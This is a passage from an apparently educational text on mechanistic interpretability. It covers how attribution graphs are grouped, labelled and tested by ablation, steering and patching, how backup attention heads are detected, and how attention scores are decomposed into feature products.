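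The near absence of "National" from the graph is partly expected, because its initial is already in the prompt and the model doesn't need to produce it. But the word may still affect the output by shifting attention, which the graph treats as fixed. A word's absence from the graph is therefore only weak evidence that the model ignored it.

### Why features need grouping

Three features are active on "Digital". They respond to the word in different cases and contexts, but only its first letter matters here, and all three have positive edges to the same later nodes. Treating them as one supernode therefore loses little information.

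Feature splitting, described earlier, produces many such near-duplicates, and amplification produces more. In many models, the vectors in the residual stream grow much longer from layer to layer, so information from an early layer becomes relatively small unless later layers keep strengthening it. In graphs made from neurons or per-layer transcoders, each layer that strengthens it adds another node with the same function.

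Ameisen and colleagues grouped features that were active in similar contexts, promoted similar tokens or had similar connections, depending on the claim they wanted to illustrate. They generally wanted the members of a group to promote one another and to affect later nodes in the same direction. They tried clustering features automatically by their output vectors or their edges, but no automatic method produced all the groups they needed.

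To calculate the edge from one supernode to another, the researcher first adds up, for each feature in the target group, the shares of its input that come from the source group. They then average these sums over the target group, weighting each feature by the share of its input that comes from outside the target group.

For example, suppose "say DAG" contains two features. The first gets all its input from other groups, including 40% from "say DA…". The second gets 75% of its input from the first feature and 10% from "say DA…". A plain average would make the edge 25%. The weighted average gives the second feature a weight of only 0.25, because the rest of its input comes from the first, so the edge is (1 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.10) / 1.25 = 34%.

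### How a grouped graph can mislead

A researcher who expects the model to go from Dallas to Texas to Austin may too readily put a loosely related feature in the "Texas" group. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, so they could not adjust the groups to make the tests succeed. Their expectations could still have shaped the groups, and they call their diagrams "subjectively determined simplifications".

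Group labels also hide a feature's other meanings. In the graph for Michael Jordan's sport, one feature in the "Michael Jordan" group responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to the name. One of the Texas features on the Dallas prompt responds to texts about the state's law and government. Including such features is reasonable if the meaning they share with the group is what matters for the prompt. On a prompt about Texan law, however, the label "Texas" would leave out the feature's link to law and government, which is the important part.

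A broad label can merge several steps into one. Where Ameisen and colleagues could see fine detail, they found that features at different depths had different roles. They think labels such as "harmful request" probably hide a similar sequence of specialised steps.

The boxes in a diagram can also represent very different numbers of features. In the acronym graph, the group for D in first position has six features, while the group for A in second position has only one. Inhibiting that feature at the standard strength had only a minor effect on the output.

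Finally, the diagrams omit nodes that the model needs to produce the answer, such as the features that recognise a maths problem or promote numbers in general. These nodes don't explain why the model chose one number over another.

### How often the graphs are readable

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is difficult to quantify precisely. The estimate applies to one model and one set of features. Their published examples come from the successful cases, and even those capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

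When a graph was readable, an experienced researcher could sometimes spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understood the overall picture within one to two hours, not counting tests. Lindsey and colleagues report in *The Circuits Research Landscape* that replications on smaller open models also produced graphs that generally made sense, though some components were uninterpretable and some pieces were missing.

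### Automated grouping and labelling

At an hour or more per graph, people can read only a small number of prompts. *ADAG* automates both grouping and labelling for circuits made of neurons. It begins by calculating an attribution profile for each neuron on each prompt, which consists of two lists:

$$\text{in}_i = x_i^{\top}\, \frac{\partial v}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \text{out}_j = v\, \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial v}.$$

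Here $v$ is the neuron's activation, $x_i$ is the starting vector of token $i$, and $y_j$ is the logit of the $j$-th most likely output. The first list measures how much each prompt token contributes to the neuron's activation, and the second measures how much the neuron contributes to each likely output. Both include effects that pass through other neurons.

The usual evidence for a label leaves out many of these effects because it focuses on the position where the neuron is active. In a random sample of neurons from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers.

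To compare two neurons, the system calculates the cosine similarity of their input lists, $a$, and of their output lists, $b$. It sets negative values to zero and takes the harmonic mean:

$$s = \frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

Suppose two neurons both respond to "Dallas", but one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it, so $a$ is 0.9 and $b$ is −0.5. An ordinary average would give a similarity of 0.2, but the harmonic mean gives zero, which helps keep the two neurons in separate groups. The system averages $s$ over all prompts where both neurons appear, then clusters the neurons into a number of groups that the researchers choose by hand.

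With 64 groups on a set of questions about state capitals, almost no pairs of neurons within a group had opposite effects on every likely output, compared with 10.3% of pairs under k-means, a standard clustering method. However, the groups were not sharply separated. Their silhouette score was 0.19, on a scale from −1 to 1 where scores near 0 mean that groups overlap.

To label a group, one language model writes candidate descriptions of its inputs and outputs, and another predicts the group's profile from each description. The system keeps the descriptions whose predictions correlate best with the real values. On eight groups people had assembled for the Dallas question, the automated input descriptions scored 0.774 on average, against 0.779 for a human expert's. The output descriptions scored 0.812 against 0.648. The comparison is biased towards the automated system, because it chose the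 best of 20 attempts using the same score. On the "say Austin" group, its output description tied with the expert's, and its input description was worse (0.437 against 0.665).

Ablating the groups in Llama gave results that mostly matched their labels. The model normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Ablating the group labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Ablating "Dallas Texas" reduced "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Ablating a group that suppresses southern capitals raised "Austin" to 98.4%. Most other ablations had little effect.

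The method also worked on a prompt not taken from earlier circuit studies, which sometimes leads Llama to give dangerous advice about leftover pills. Ablating a group labelled "pills safety redirect", which responds to the word "pills", raised the rate of harmful answers from 28% to 88%.

Some of the labels are poor, though. One group is called "Los Angeles California" in one list and "state tokens" in another. In Qwen3 32B, ablating a group called "Sacramento S-capitals" cut the probability of "Austin" on the Dallas question to 1%, because the group promotes capitals in general. Anyone who took the label literally would have expected no effect. On the sum 18 + 24, neither ablating nor doubling any single group changed the model's top answer.

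*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses a simpler method on Gemma-2 2B. GPT-5 mini describes each transcoder feature from five texts and the tokens the feature promotes and suppresses, then sorts the descriptions into groups. This cost about 5 cents for a graph of 40–80 features and 60 cents for one with around 585. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) instead groups features by how they respond to a few related prompts.

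Patel and colleagues compared their automated groups with the groups in 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model read a description of a group and had to pick which of ten feature descriptions belonged to it. The model was right 80.8% of the time for automated groups similar in size to the human ones, and 66.6% of the time for the human groups. The automated groups had an advantage because GPT-5 mini had formed them from the same kind of descriptions, whereas people may also group features by their connections. When the test used texts that activate the features instead of descriptions, the model's accuracy was almost the same for automated and human groups (81.7% and 81.8%).

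The method found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 graphs of two-step questions about capitals. But its labels for arithmetic were too coarse to show the known steps. It also ignores each feature's layer, position and connections, so even when the groups are well named, the researcher still has to use the edges to put them in order.

Patel and colleagues also used it to search for circuits nobody had thought to look for. They annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, had another language model select ten, and found two of those interesting. One was for the text "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", after which the model they were studying predicted "Fork". The graph contained many features for rivers and streams, although the text never mentions water. When they let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River".

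## Testing the circuit by intervention

The river features in the "North Fork" graph may explain why the model predicted "Fork", but the graph alone can't confirm this because it describes a rewritten copy of the model, which may reach the same output in a different way. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat their graphs as hypotheses. To test one, a researcher changes some units inside the original model and checks whether later units and the output change as the graph implies.

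### Ablation, steering and patching

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation with a neutral value. Zero ablation uses 0, mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a dataset, and resample ablation uses its activation on a randomly chosen prompt.

The choice of replacement value can change the results considerably. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on the Michael Jordan prompt and averages 4 on similar prompts. Zero ablation removes all 5, including the 4 that is typical of such prompts, while mean ablation removes only the 1 that is particular to this prompt. Arora and colleagues used mean ablation for their main results because zero ablation, though simpler, may create activations that the model never normally has. The mean can also be a value the neuron never takes, for example if its activation is always either 0 or 8. Resampling always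 gives a value that the neuron really takes, but each value carries information from its own prompt, so the researcher has to average the results over many draws.

Steering multiplies an activation by a factor or shifts it by a fixed amount. In *DifFRACT*'s terms, a factor below 1 suppresses a feature, a factor above 1 amplifies it, and a negative factor inverts its contribution.

Patching copies a component's activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another, usually a matched prompt that calls for a different answer. In noising, the researcher runs the original prompt and inserts the activation from the matched prompt, which tests whether the model needs the original activation. In denoising, the researcher runs the matched prompt and inserts the original activation, which tests whether that activation is enough to restore the original answer.

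### Constrained and iterative patching

A feature in a cross-layer transcoder writes to several layers, so altering its output at each layer while the model runs can count its effect twice. Suppose the feature writes to layers 2 and 3, and the MLP in layer 3 normally responds to the output of layer 2. Altering the feature's output at layer 2 then already changes the output of layer 3, and altering its contribution to layer 3 as well adds the same effect again. Over many layers, the excess can become large.

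Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record the attention shares, the MLP outputs $m^{\ell}$ and the feature's activation $a_s$.
2. Choose a steering factor $k$ and a range of layers.
3. For each layer $\ell$ in the range, calculate a new MLP output by adding the change in what the feature writes there:

$$\tilde m^{\ell} = m^{\ell} + (k-1)\, a_s\, d_s^{\ell}.$$

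4. Run the model with the MLP outputs fixed at these values up to the end of the range, and let the later MLPs respond normally. Keep the attention shares at their recorded values throughout.

Here $d_s^{\ell}$ is the vector the feature writes to layer $\ell$. A factor of 0 removes the feature, and a factor of −1 reverses it. No MLP inside the range can react to the change, so each contribution counts only once.

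Iterative patching lets features inside the range react, so it captures the knock-on effects that constrained patching blocks. The researcher changes a feature, recomputes later features layer by layer from the altered residual stream, and puts the resulting state back into the model at the end of the range. However, this method encodes and decodes the activations at every layer, so errors can build up. It also makes it harder to tell which edge caused a change. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for testing graphs.

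Constrained patching makes some results inevitable. Suppose a graph contains the chain A → B → C → "DAG", where feature B reads from layer 8 and C from layer 12, and the patching range ends at layer 8. With attention frozen, A's contribution to B's input is a fixed linear term, so inhibiting A must reduce that input. A drop in B therefore confirms little beyond the arithmetic used to compute the edge.

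A drop in C tests the circuit because the effect has to pass through the original MLPs in the layers between, which may not behave as expected from the transcoder features. The change in the "DAG" logit is a test for the same reason. But if A also has a direct edge to C, part of C's drop is also guaranteed.

These experiments hold the attention shares fixed, so they cannot detect a feature that works by changing where heads attend. A circuit can pass every such test while leaving out an important effect on attention.

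### Inhibiting the acronym circuit

On the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", Ameisen and colleagues inhibited one supernode at a time by multiplying the normal activation of each of its features by −1. Inhibiting "Digital", "Analytics" or "Group" weakened the features for that word's letter, in addition to the effect on "say DA…" described earlier.

The drop in the letter features is weak evidence, because those features have direct edges from the words. The effects further along the chain, on "say DAG" and the "DAG" logit, are more informative.

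As the previous section mentioned, inhibiting "say …A", the group for A as the second letter, had a minor effect. That intervention also used a factor of −1. The group has only one feature, and it affects the logit mostly through "say DA…". Ameisen and colleagues did see an effect at a factor of −5. A factor of −1 changes an activation by twice its normal value and a factor of −5 by six times, so the second intervention was three times as large. The weak result at −1 is therefore poor evidence against including the group in the circuit, but the result at −5 doesn't show that the group matters much at its normal strength.

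In the graph, the "Analytics" features work mainly through groups in layer 13 and later. These groups can respond to the inhibition of "Analytics" only if the patching range ends before it reaches them. As the range gets longer, the effect of the inhibition should therefore level off before layer 13 and then shrink. This is a stricter test of the graph than checking whether inhibition lowers the logit, which many wrong graphs would also correctly predict.

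Predictions that something will *not* change are useful for the same reason. In the graph for Michael Jordan's sport, the name and the word "sport" promote "basketball" along separate paths. Inhibiting either supernode had a large effect on the "basketball" logit but a smaller one on the other supernode, as expected if the paths run in parallel.

### Unnatural strengths and favourable layers

Setting features to zero often has too little effect to change the model's answer. Ameisen and colleagues often had to set them to negative multiples of their original activations instead, and when they added a feature that wasn't active on the prompt, they often set it well above its typical strength. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism, even when the features play the roles shown in the graph. Other features and the error terms may carry the rest, in which case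 the researcher has to push the known features harder to compensate.

A strong intervention risks putting the model into a state it never normally enters. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, note that some experiments have multiplied feature values by up to 15. They also show that using natural values doesn't always prevent this problem. Suppose the natural activations for some category fill a circle of radius $r$ centred at the origin, and two of them are $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the circle, about $1.41r$ from the centre, even though each coordinate is a natural value.

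Grant and colleagues found that several common intervention methods, including sparse autoencoders, produce activations unlike the model's usual ones. Many of these activations are harmless because the unusual part doesn't affect later layers. Others activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. In the worst case, that pathway produces the answer the researcher predicted, so the test appears to confirm a mechanism that played no part in the original output.

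It helps to try a range of intervention strengths and report the smallest one that changes the model's answer. An effect that grows steadily from small changes is easier to trust than one that appears suddenly at a strength of −5 or beyond, where another pathway may be responsible.

Researchers can also make an effect look stronger by choosing the layers after seeing the results. For each supernode in the acronym circuit, Ameisen and colleagues ended the patching range at whichever layer lowered the logit most. They acknowledge that this makes the validation coarse, as does changing whole groups and checking mainly the direction of the effect. One reason to choose the layer this way is that a range that ends too late blocks the features that should respond. But the largest of many measurements will usually be larger than a typical one, so it is better to show the effect for every range, or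 to choose the range on some prompts and use it unchanged on others.

### Controls

A drop in the "DAG" logit is weak evidence for the circuit if changing unrelated features by the same amount would have caused a similar drop. The researcher therefore needs a comparison set that matches the circuit in the size of the change, not just in the number of features. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) measures the length of the vector that the circuit's features jointly write to the residual stream. It then collects other features in random order until their joint vector has about the same length, and ablates those instead of the circuit.

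When the intervention moves the residual stream along one direction, the control can be a random direction. This is a weak control, because most random directions have little to do with anything the model represents. *SteerCheck* (2026) adds two stricter controls. The first uses random directions within the eight dimensions along which activations vary most. The second uses the same paired examples as the steering direction, but randomly reverses the sign of each pair's difference before averaging. This is meant to remove the link to the concept while keeping the data and method the same.

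The researcher should also check what else the intervention changes. If inhibiting "say DAG" makes "DAG" less likely but also makes the model produce nonsense, the features may be needed for writing any text. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) amplified three features of a Gemma model together, and 58.3% of its outputs on unrelated control prompts broke down. Random directions of the same strength caused this in only 1.7% of cases. The damage came from those particular features, not the size of the change, so testing random directions alone would not have revealed it.

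Predictions are most convincing when the researcher fixes them before running the test. *DifFRACT* built about 150 graphs and kept those that suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the intervention later succeeded. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* cites the study of planned rhymes in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* as another example. That study relied on two conditions that could each have failed. The model had to represent the rhyming word before writing it, and that representation had to affect whether the model wrote it.

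A circuit meant to explain more than one prompt also needs to be tested on prompts that weren't used to find it. This is why Arora and colleagues tested their agreement circuit on separate pairs of sentences.

### Measuring a whole circuit

Changing one group at a time tests individual steps. To test the circuit as a whole, Arora and colleagues measure the logit difference between two answers under four conditions: with nothing ablated ($m_{\text{full}}$), with everything ablated ($m_{\text{none}}$), with only the circuit left intact ($m_{\text{circuit}}$), and with only the rest of the model left intact ($m_{\text{rest}}$). Averaging each over the test prompts, they calculate

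$$\text{circuit faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{none}}}, \qquad \text{circuit completeness} = \frac{m_{\text{rest}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{none}}}.$$

For example, suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4, and ablating everything reduces it to 0. The circuit alone gives 3.2, and the model without the circuit gives 1. Faithfulness is then 3.2/4 = 0.8 and completeness is 1/4 = 0.25. The circuit reproduces most of the behaviour by itself, but the rest of the model still produces a quarter of it without the circuit.

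If the contributions of the circuit and the rest of the model were additive, the two scores would sum to 1. Here they sum to 1.05, which indicates a little redundancy, meaning that both can produce some of the same effect. With complete redundancy, either could produce the answer alone, and both scores would be 1. A sum below 1 means that the circuit depends on components outside it.

Scores can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026), patching all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference on the indirect-object task by 3.68, and patching only the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered it more. The completeness score would be negative, because when only those 26 heads are patched, the remaining heads push the logit difference below its value when every head is patched.

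### How well graphs predict interventions

Ameisen and colleagues also tested their graphs on 20 prompts by ablating each feature in the graph and recording how much the activation of each later feature changed. They compared each change with the ablated feature's influence on the later feature over all paths in the graph. The Spearman correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the feature pairs identically. Few pairs had high influence but no effect, or low influence but a large effect.

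This is good evidence that influence helps identify which features affect each other, but weaker evidence for the exact steps of a chain. Influence has no sign, so the researchers compared it with the absolute size of each change. The result therefore doesn't show whether the graph is right about which features promote and which suppress. Some of the agreement probably comes from direct edges, where constrained patching nearly guarantees it.

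A stricter test compares the whole internal state of two models. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the local replacement model and the original, then compared how their residual streams shifted. One layer later, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The normalised squared error was already about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. The replacement model was much less accurate about the size of the shift than about its direction, perhaps because it keeps the normalisation factors fixed.

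Larger transcoders did not fix this. The largest ones appeared slightly less faithful, even though they reconstruct the MLP outputs more accurately. Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar cosine scores, but their errors grew slightly faster after several layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for predicting a change's effects a few layers later than at the other end of the model.

### A check against a known circuit

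Researchers can also test a method for finding circuits on a behaviour already explained by other means. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* did this with the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which a model should complete with a number above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already found, in 2023, neurons in GPT-2 small that together promote later years and suppress earlier ones.

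Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features and computed a graph for this one prompt. The researchers took the 16 features with the strongest edges to each of the top ten logits. They then ran the prompt with other starting years and calculated how much each feature directly contributed to every possible end year.

The most influential group consisted of features for larger numbers. One of these, in layer 8, was the strongest input to the answer "18". It is usually active just before the later years in texts full of dates, and it once responded to a date in Roman numerals. But on the test prompts, it mostly promoted years above 60, whatever the starting year. Other features had very narrow ranges. One contributed only when the starting year was between 6 and 14, and another only when it was 11. A fairly influential feature promoted small numbers, the opposite of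 what the task requires.

This pattern arises partly because a feature always writes the same vectors. Changing the starting year can only strengthen or weaken a feature's effects on all the end years together, so no single feature can move the boundary between "too early" and "late enough" as the starting year changes. The model needs several features that are active for different starting years, and Goodfire suggests that other prompts would reveal more of these narrow features.

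The graph also contained features with no obvious counterpart in the earlier work. One promotes even numbers after odd ones, and in ordinary text it activates just before the second half of contrasts such as "pros and cons". Another promotes multiples of 5.

The transcoder found relevant parts without the painstaking interventions of the original study, but its results were less clean because they included distracting features. Goodfire thinks combining several prompts might remove some of these. The comparison also relied on direct contributions to the logits, and no one ablated the features to see whether the model's preference for later years disappeared. It therefore shows that the method can find the right kind of feature, but not that it can recover the known circuit.

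### When removing a component changes nothing

All of these tests can fail if the model has more than one way to produce the answer. In the indirect-object circuit, for example, backup heads take over when a researcher removes the three name movers. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. A researcher who didn't know about the backup heads might conclude that the name movers hardly matter.

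*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes such arrangements as logic gates. A component needs all of its inputs in an AND gate and any one of them in an OR gate, while in an ADDER gate each input contributes separately. The table shows an invented case in which two inputs, A and B, together raise a logit by 2. The noising column shows how much the logit falls after removing A alone, and the denoising column shows how much it rises after restoring A alone.

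| Gate | Noising: remove A | Remove A and B | Denoising: restore A | Noising minus denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| OR | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| ADDER | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Noising therefore misses OR gates, and denoising misses AND gates. Most methods for finding circuits use noising, so the circuits they find tend to leave out alternative routes. A circuit with only one branch of an OR gate can still be perfectly faithful, because that branch is enough to produce the answer. But it can't be complete, because the other branch keeps working when the researcher removes the circuit.

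*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* gives a general form of the last column. If $Y(x, z)$ is the output when the rest of the model runs on prompt $x$ and one component has its value from prompt $z$, then for an original prompt $p$ and a matched prompt $p'$,

$$\text{interaction} = Y(p, p) - Y(p', p) - Y(p, p') + Y(p', p').$$

This equals the noising effect minus the denoising effect. It measures how much a component's contribution depends on the state of the rest of the model.

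The interaction tends to be small when the two prompts are very similar. On subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differ by a single word, noising and denoising gave almost identical rankings of the heads in GPT-2 small (a Spearman correlation of 0.996). On the indirect-object task, where the prompts are less similar, the correlation was 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. A ranking of heads can therefore depend heavily on whether the researcher used noising or denoising.

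Chen and colleagues run the same search once with noising and once with denoising, then compare the edges each run finds. Edges found only by noising belong to AND gates, those found only by denoising belong to OR gates, and those found by both belong to ADDER gates. To check these labels on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, they removed one or two edges into the same component. For OR gates, removing one edge had little effect. For AND gates, removing one did about as much damage as removing two. For ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one.

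The OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, such as several name movers, while the AND gates usually joined heads with different functions. Combining the searches also gave more complete circuits on three tasks, with about the same faithfulness as noising alone. However, if one search returns far more edges than the other, ADDER edges can be mislabeled as AND or OR edges.

### Finding the backups

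Even both directions of patching can miss a backup that is inactive in the normal run, because restoring its normal value restores almost nothing. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single components in the unaltered model can fail to distinguish such a backup from a component that has nothing to do with the task. Their method, conditional co-ablation, therefore measures every candidate twice:

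1. Ablate the candidate in the normal model and measure how much the output changes.
2. Ablate the main components, such as the name movers, and use the resulting output as a new starting point.
3. Ablate the candidate as well and measure the further change.
4. Subtract the first change from the second.

A backup head might score 0.02 in the first measurement and 0.50 in the second, a difference of 0.48. The difference is 0 for a head that matters equally in both conditions, including one that matters in neither. The method needs two runs of the model per candidate and no backward passes.

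On the indirect-object task, this method ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the unaltered model and 50% for chance. As a control, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and found 16 whose removal did about as much damage as removing the name movers. Starting from these sets, the method found the backups no better than chance (40%), so its success depended on removing the right heads rather than on damaging the model in general.

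To check that the top eight heads carry out the repair, they also removed the name movers while holding these eight at their normal outputs, which prevented the heads from compensating. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads.

Evidence from other settings is weaker. The scores agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests covering four types of attention head, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, adding the selected heads to a circuit helped more than adding random heads. In five of the eight, it also helped more than adding the model's next-strongest induction heads, which is a harder comparison.

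A simpler method works when the researcher already knows the target token and its rival, as when studying a single output token. Gong and colleagues compared each head's direct contribution to the logit difference before and after removing the name movers, which identified the known backups even more reliably (97%).

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) instead stops backups from reacting. It borrows an example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, so her throw seems to have made no difference. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, then the bottle would not have broken without Suzy's throw, so her throw counts as the cause.

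One test is to patch some components while pinning certain later ones, called witnesses, to their values from before the patch. Pinning every later component would leave only the direct effect, and pinning none gives the total effect. Since researchers rarely know which components to pin, the method averages over many choices. Without pinning, the name movers in GPT-2 small scored 0.14 as a group and their backups scored 0.74, which puts the two in the wrong order. With pinning, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

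Trying every combination of attention heads would take far too long, so the same paper uses a method called JuntaLearner to learn a ranking of them. It scores each head, uses the scores to draw random sets of heads, and patches each set together. It then raises the scores of heads in the sets whose removal does the most damage. The sets start large, to catch heads that matter only in combination, and shrink during training to separate the important heads from those drawn with them by chance.

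The researchers tested it on 15 combinations of models and tasks. Besides faithfulness, they measured "kill", which is 1 minus the completeness score defined above, and "net", which is kill minus the average damage to other tasks. The table gives averages that weight small circuits more heavily, and higher is better in every column.

| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
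| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Patching one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

JuntaLearner barely beat patching heads one at a time when it used one setting per model. The tuned results look better partly because the researchers picked the best setting for each task and each measure. Its clearer advantage is speed on large models. On the slowest task in Llama 3.1 8B, training took about 15 minutes, while patching every head took 97. On the two smaller models, training was slower than patching.

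Starting with large sets and shrinking them helped in all three models, which suggests that the main benefit comes from testing components together. Pinning witnesses lowered all three scores in GPT-2 small and Llama, and in Qwen3 it raised the net score but lowered the other two.

Gong and colleagues also used only attention heads as candidates, but a researcher can apply the same idea to an acronym graph. After inhibiting the "say DAG" features, they can recalculate every later feature's direct contribution to the "DAG" logit and look for increases. The patching range has to end early enough for the later MLPs to respond, because constrained patching would otherwise keep the backup features from changing, and their compensation would not appear.

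## When attention selects the answer

Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and it continued with "Sally". The attribution graph has strong edges from "Sally" features on the earlier name to "say Sally" features and to the "Sally" logit. The graph therefore traces the output to the name in the prompt, but it doesn't show why attention carried that name forward instead of another word, such as "visiting" or "sad".

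The model probably completes this prompt by induction, the two-step mechanism described earlier. One head marks "Sally" as the token after "Aunt", and at the second "Aunt" an induction head attends to the marked token and copies the name. The match between the two occurrences of "Aunt" therefore determines the answer, but the graph omits it because the method freezes the attention shares.

### How does a model choose "B"?

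Researchers could guess the missing step for "Aunt Sally" because they already knew about induction. Ameisen and colleagues also asked Haiku what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answered "B", and in the graph this answer comes mainly from a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". A direct path from the letter "B" and a path through a "say B" feature also lead to the answer. None of these paths depends on 1945 being the right year. If Haiku had answered "C", a graph with "(c)" in place of "(b)" would presumably have looked just as convincing.

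Looking further, the researchers found three features that seem to be active on the correct option of a multiple-choice question. They suggested that these features guide attention, roughly as follows:

1. Attention copies information about the letter "B" to the "1945" token.
2. "Correct answer" features become active on that token.
3. At the last position, a feature for needing an answer matches the "correct answer" features, so a head attends to "1945" and copies the "B" information stored there.
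4. This information leads later heads to attend to the letter "B" itself.

The researchers had tested only parts of this explanation. Freezing attention kept the answer from changing, so the choice depends on attention. Activating the three features on option C made the model answer "C", so those features also affect the choice. But neither result shows that heads use these features as keys, which the third step requires. The researchers also didn't know whether a "need answer" feature existed, or whether any particular head was responsible for the selection. The model might instead give "B" and "1945" a shared internal tag and use it to attend directly to the letter.

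### Splitting an attention score into products

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a way to test such ideas. Before the softmax, a head's score for attending from position $t$ to position $s$ is

$$z_{t,s} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\; x_t^{\top}\, W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_s,$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's query and key matrices and $d$ is the length of its query vectors. For a fixed $x_s$, the score is linear in $x_t$, and the reverse is also true. If a sparse autoencoder (SAE) writes each residual vector as a sum of features, a constant and an error, the score therefore splits into products:

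$$z_{t,s} = \sum_{i,j} a_i(t)\, a_j(s)\, w_{ij} + \text{terms with a constant or an error}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{f_i^{\top}\, W_Q^{\top} W_K\, f_j}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

Here $a_i(t)$ is the activation of feature $i$ at position $t$, and $f_i$ is the vector it writes. As *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out, $w_{ij}$ depends only on the weights, so it measures how strongly a head could respond to a pair of features on any prompt. (Normalisation makes this approximate, and many models also rotate queries and keys by position, which makes $w_{ij}$ depend on the distance between the tokens.)

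The table applies this to the war question with invented numbers. A "need answer" feature has activation 2 at the last position. The "correct answer" feature has activation 3 on 1945 and 0 elsewhere, and a "year" feature has activation 1 on all three options.

| Query side | Key side | Weight | 1776 | 1945 | 1865 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "need answer" | "correct answer" | 0.4 | 0 | 2.4 | 0 |
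| constant | "correct answer" | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| "need answer" | "year" | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Score** | | | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| **Share of attention** | | | 4.5% | 91% | 4.5% |

The "year" row adds to every score but has no effect on the choice, because softmax depends only on differences between scores. The example also shows that the method explains scores but not attention shares, which depend on how the scores at different positions compare. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. If something raised the score for 1865 to 3.5, the share for 1945 would fall to 49% even though its own score stayed the same. The products for the other positions contain this information, but a researcher has to look through them by hand.

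### Which head carried the edge?

A model has many heads, so the researcher also needs to know which ones mattered for a given edge. In a transcoder graph, an edge can span many layers, and information can take many routes through the heads in between. If information can pass through any one of 16 heads in each layer or bypass them all, four layers allow 17⁴, or about 83,500, routes.

Kamath and colleagues avoid this by using features of the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer of attention. The contribution of head $h$ to the edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$, which they call its head loading, is then

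$$a_s\, a_t\, \big(v_t^{\top}\, W_O^{h} W_V^{h}\, v_s\big)\, A^{h}_{p_t,\,p_s},$$

where $v_s$ and $v_t$ are the features' vectors and the last factor is the attention from the target's position to the source's. The price is that effects through MLP layers are no longer linear, as they are with transcoders, so those parts of the graph may be harder to interpret or hold only for the prompt at hand.

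### What the products revealed

On the Aunt Sally prompt, the heads that carried "Sally" forward attended both to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the "Sally" token, but only in the important heads' keys. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common aunt names instead.

They also traced how "Sally" came to carry that label. Heads attended from the name to the word before it, "Aunt", mainly because a "first name" feature on the query side matched a "title preceding name" feature on "Aunt". Both steps of induction were therefore present, but they worked on categories broader than exact tokens.

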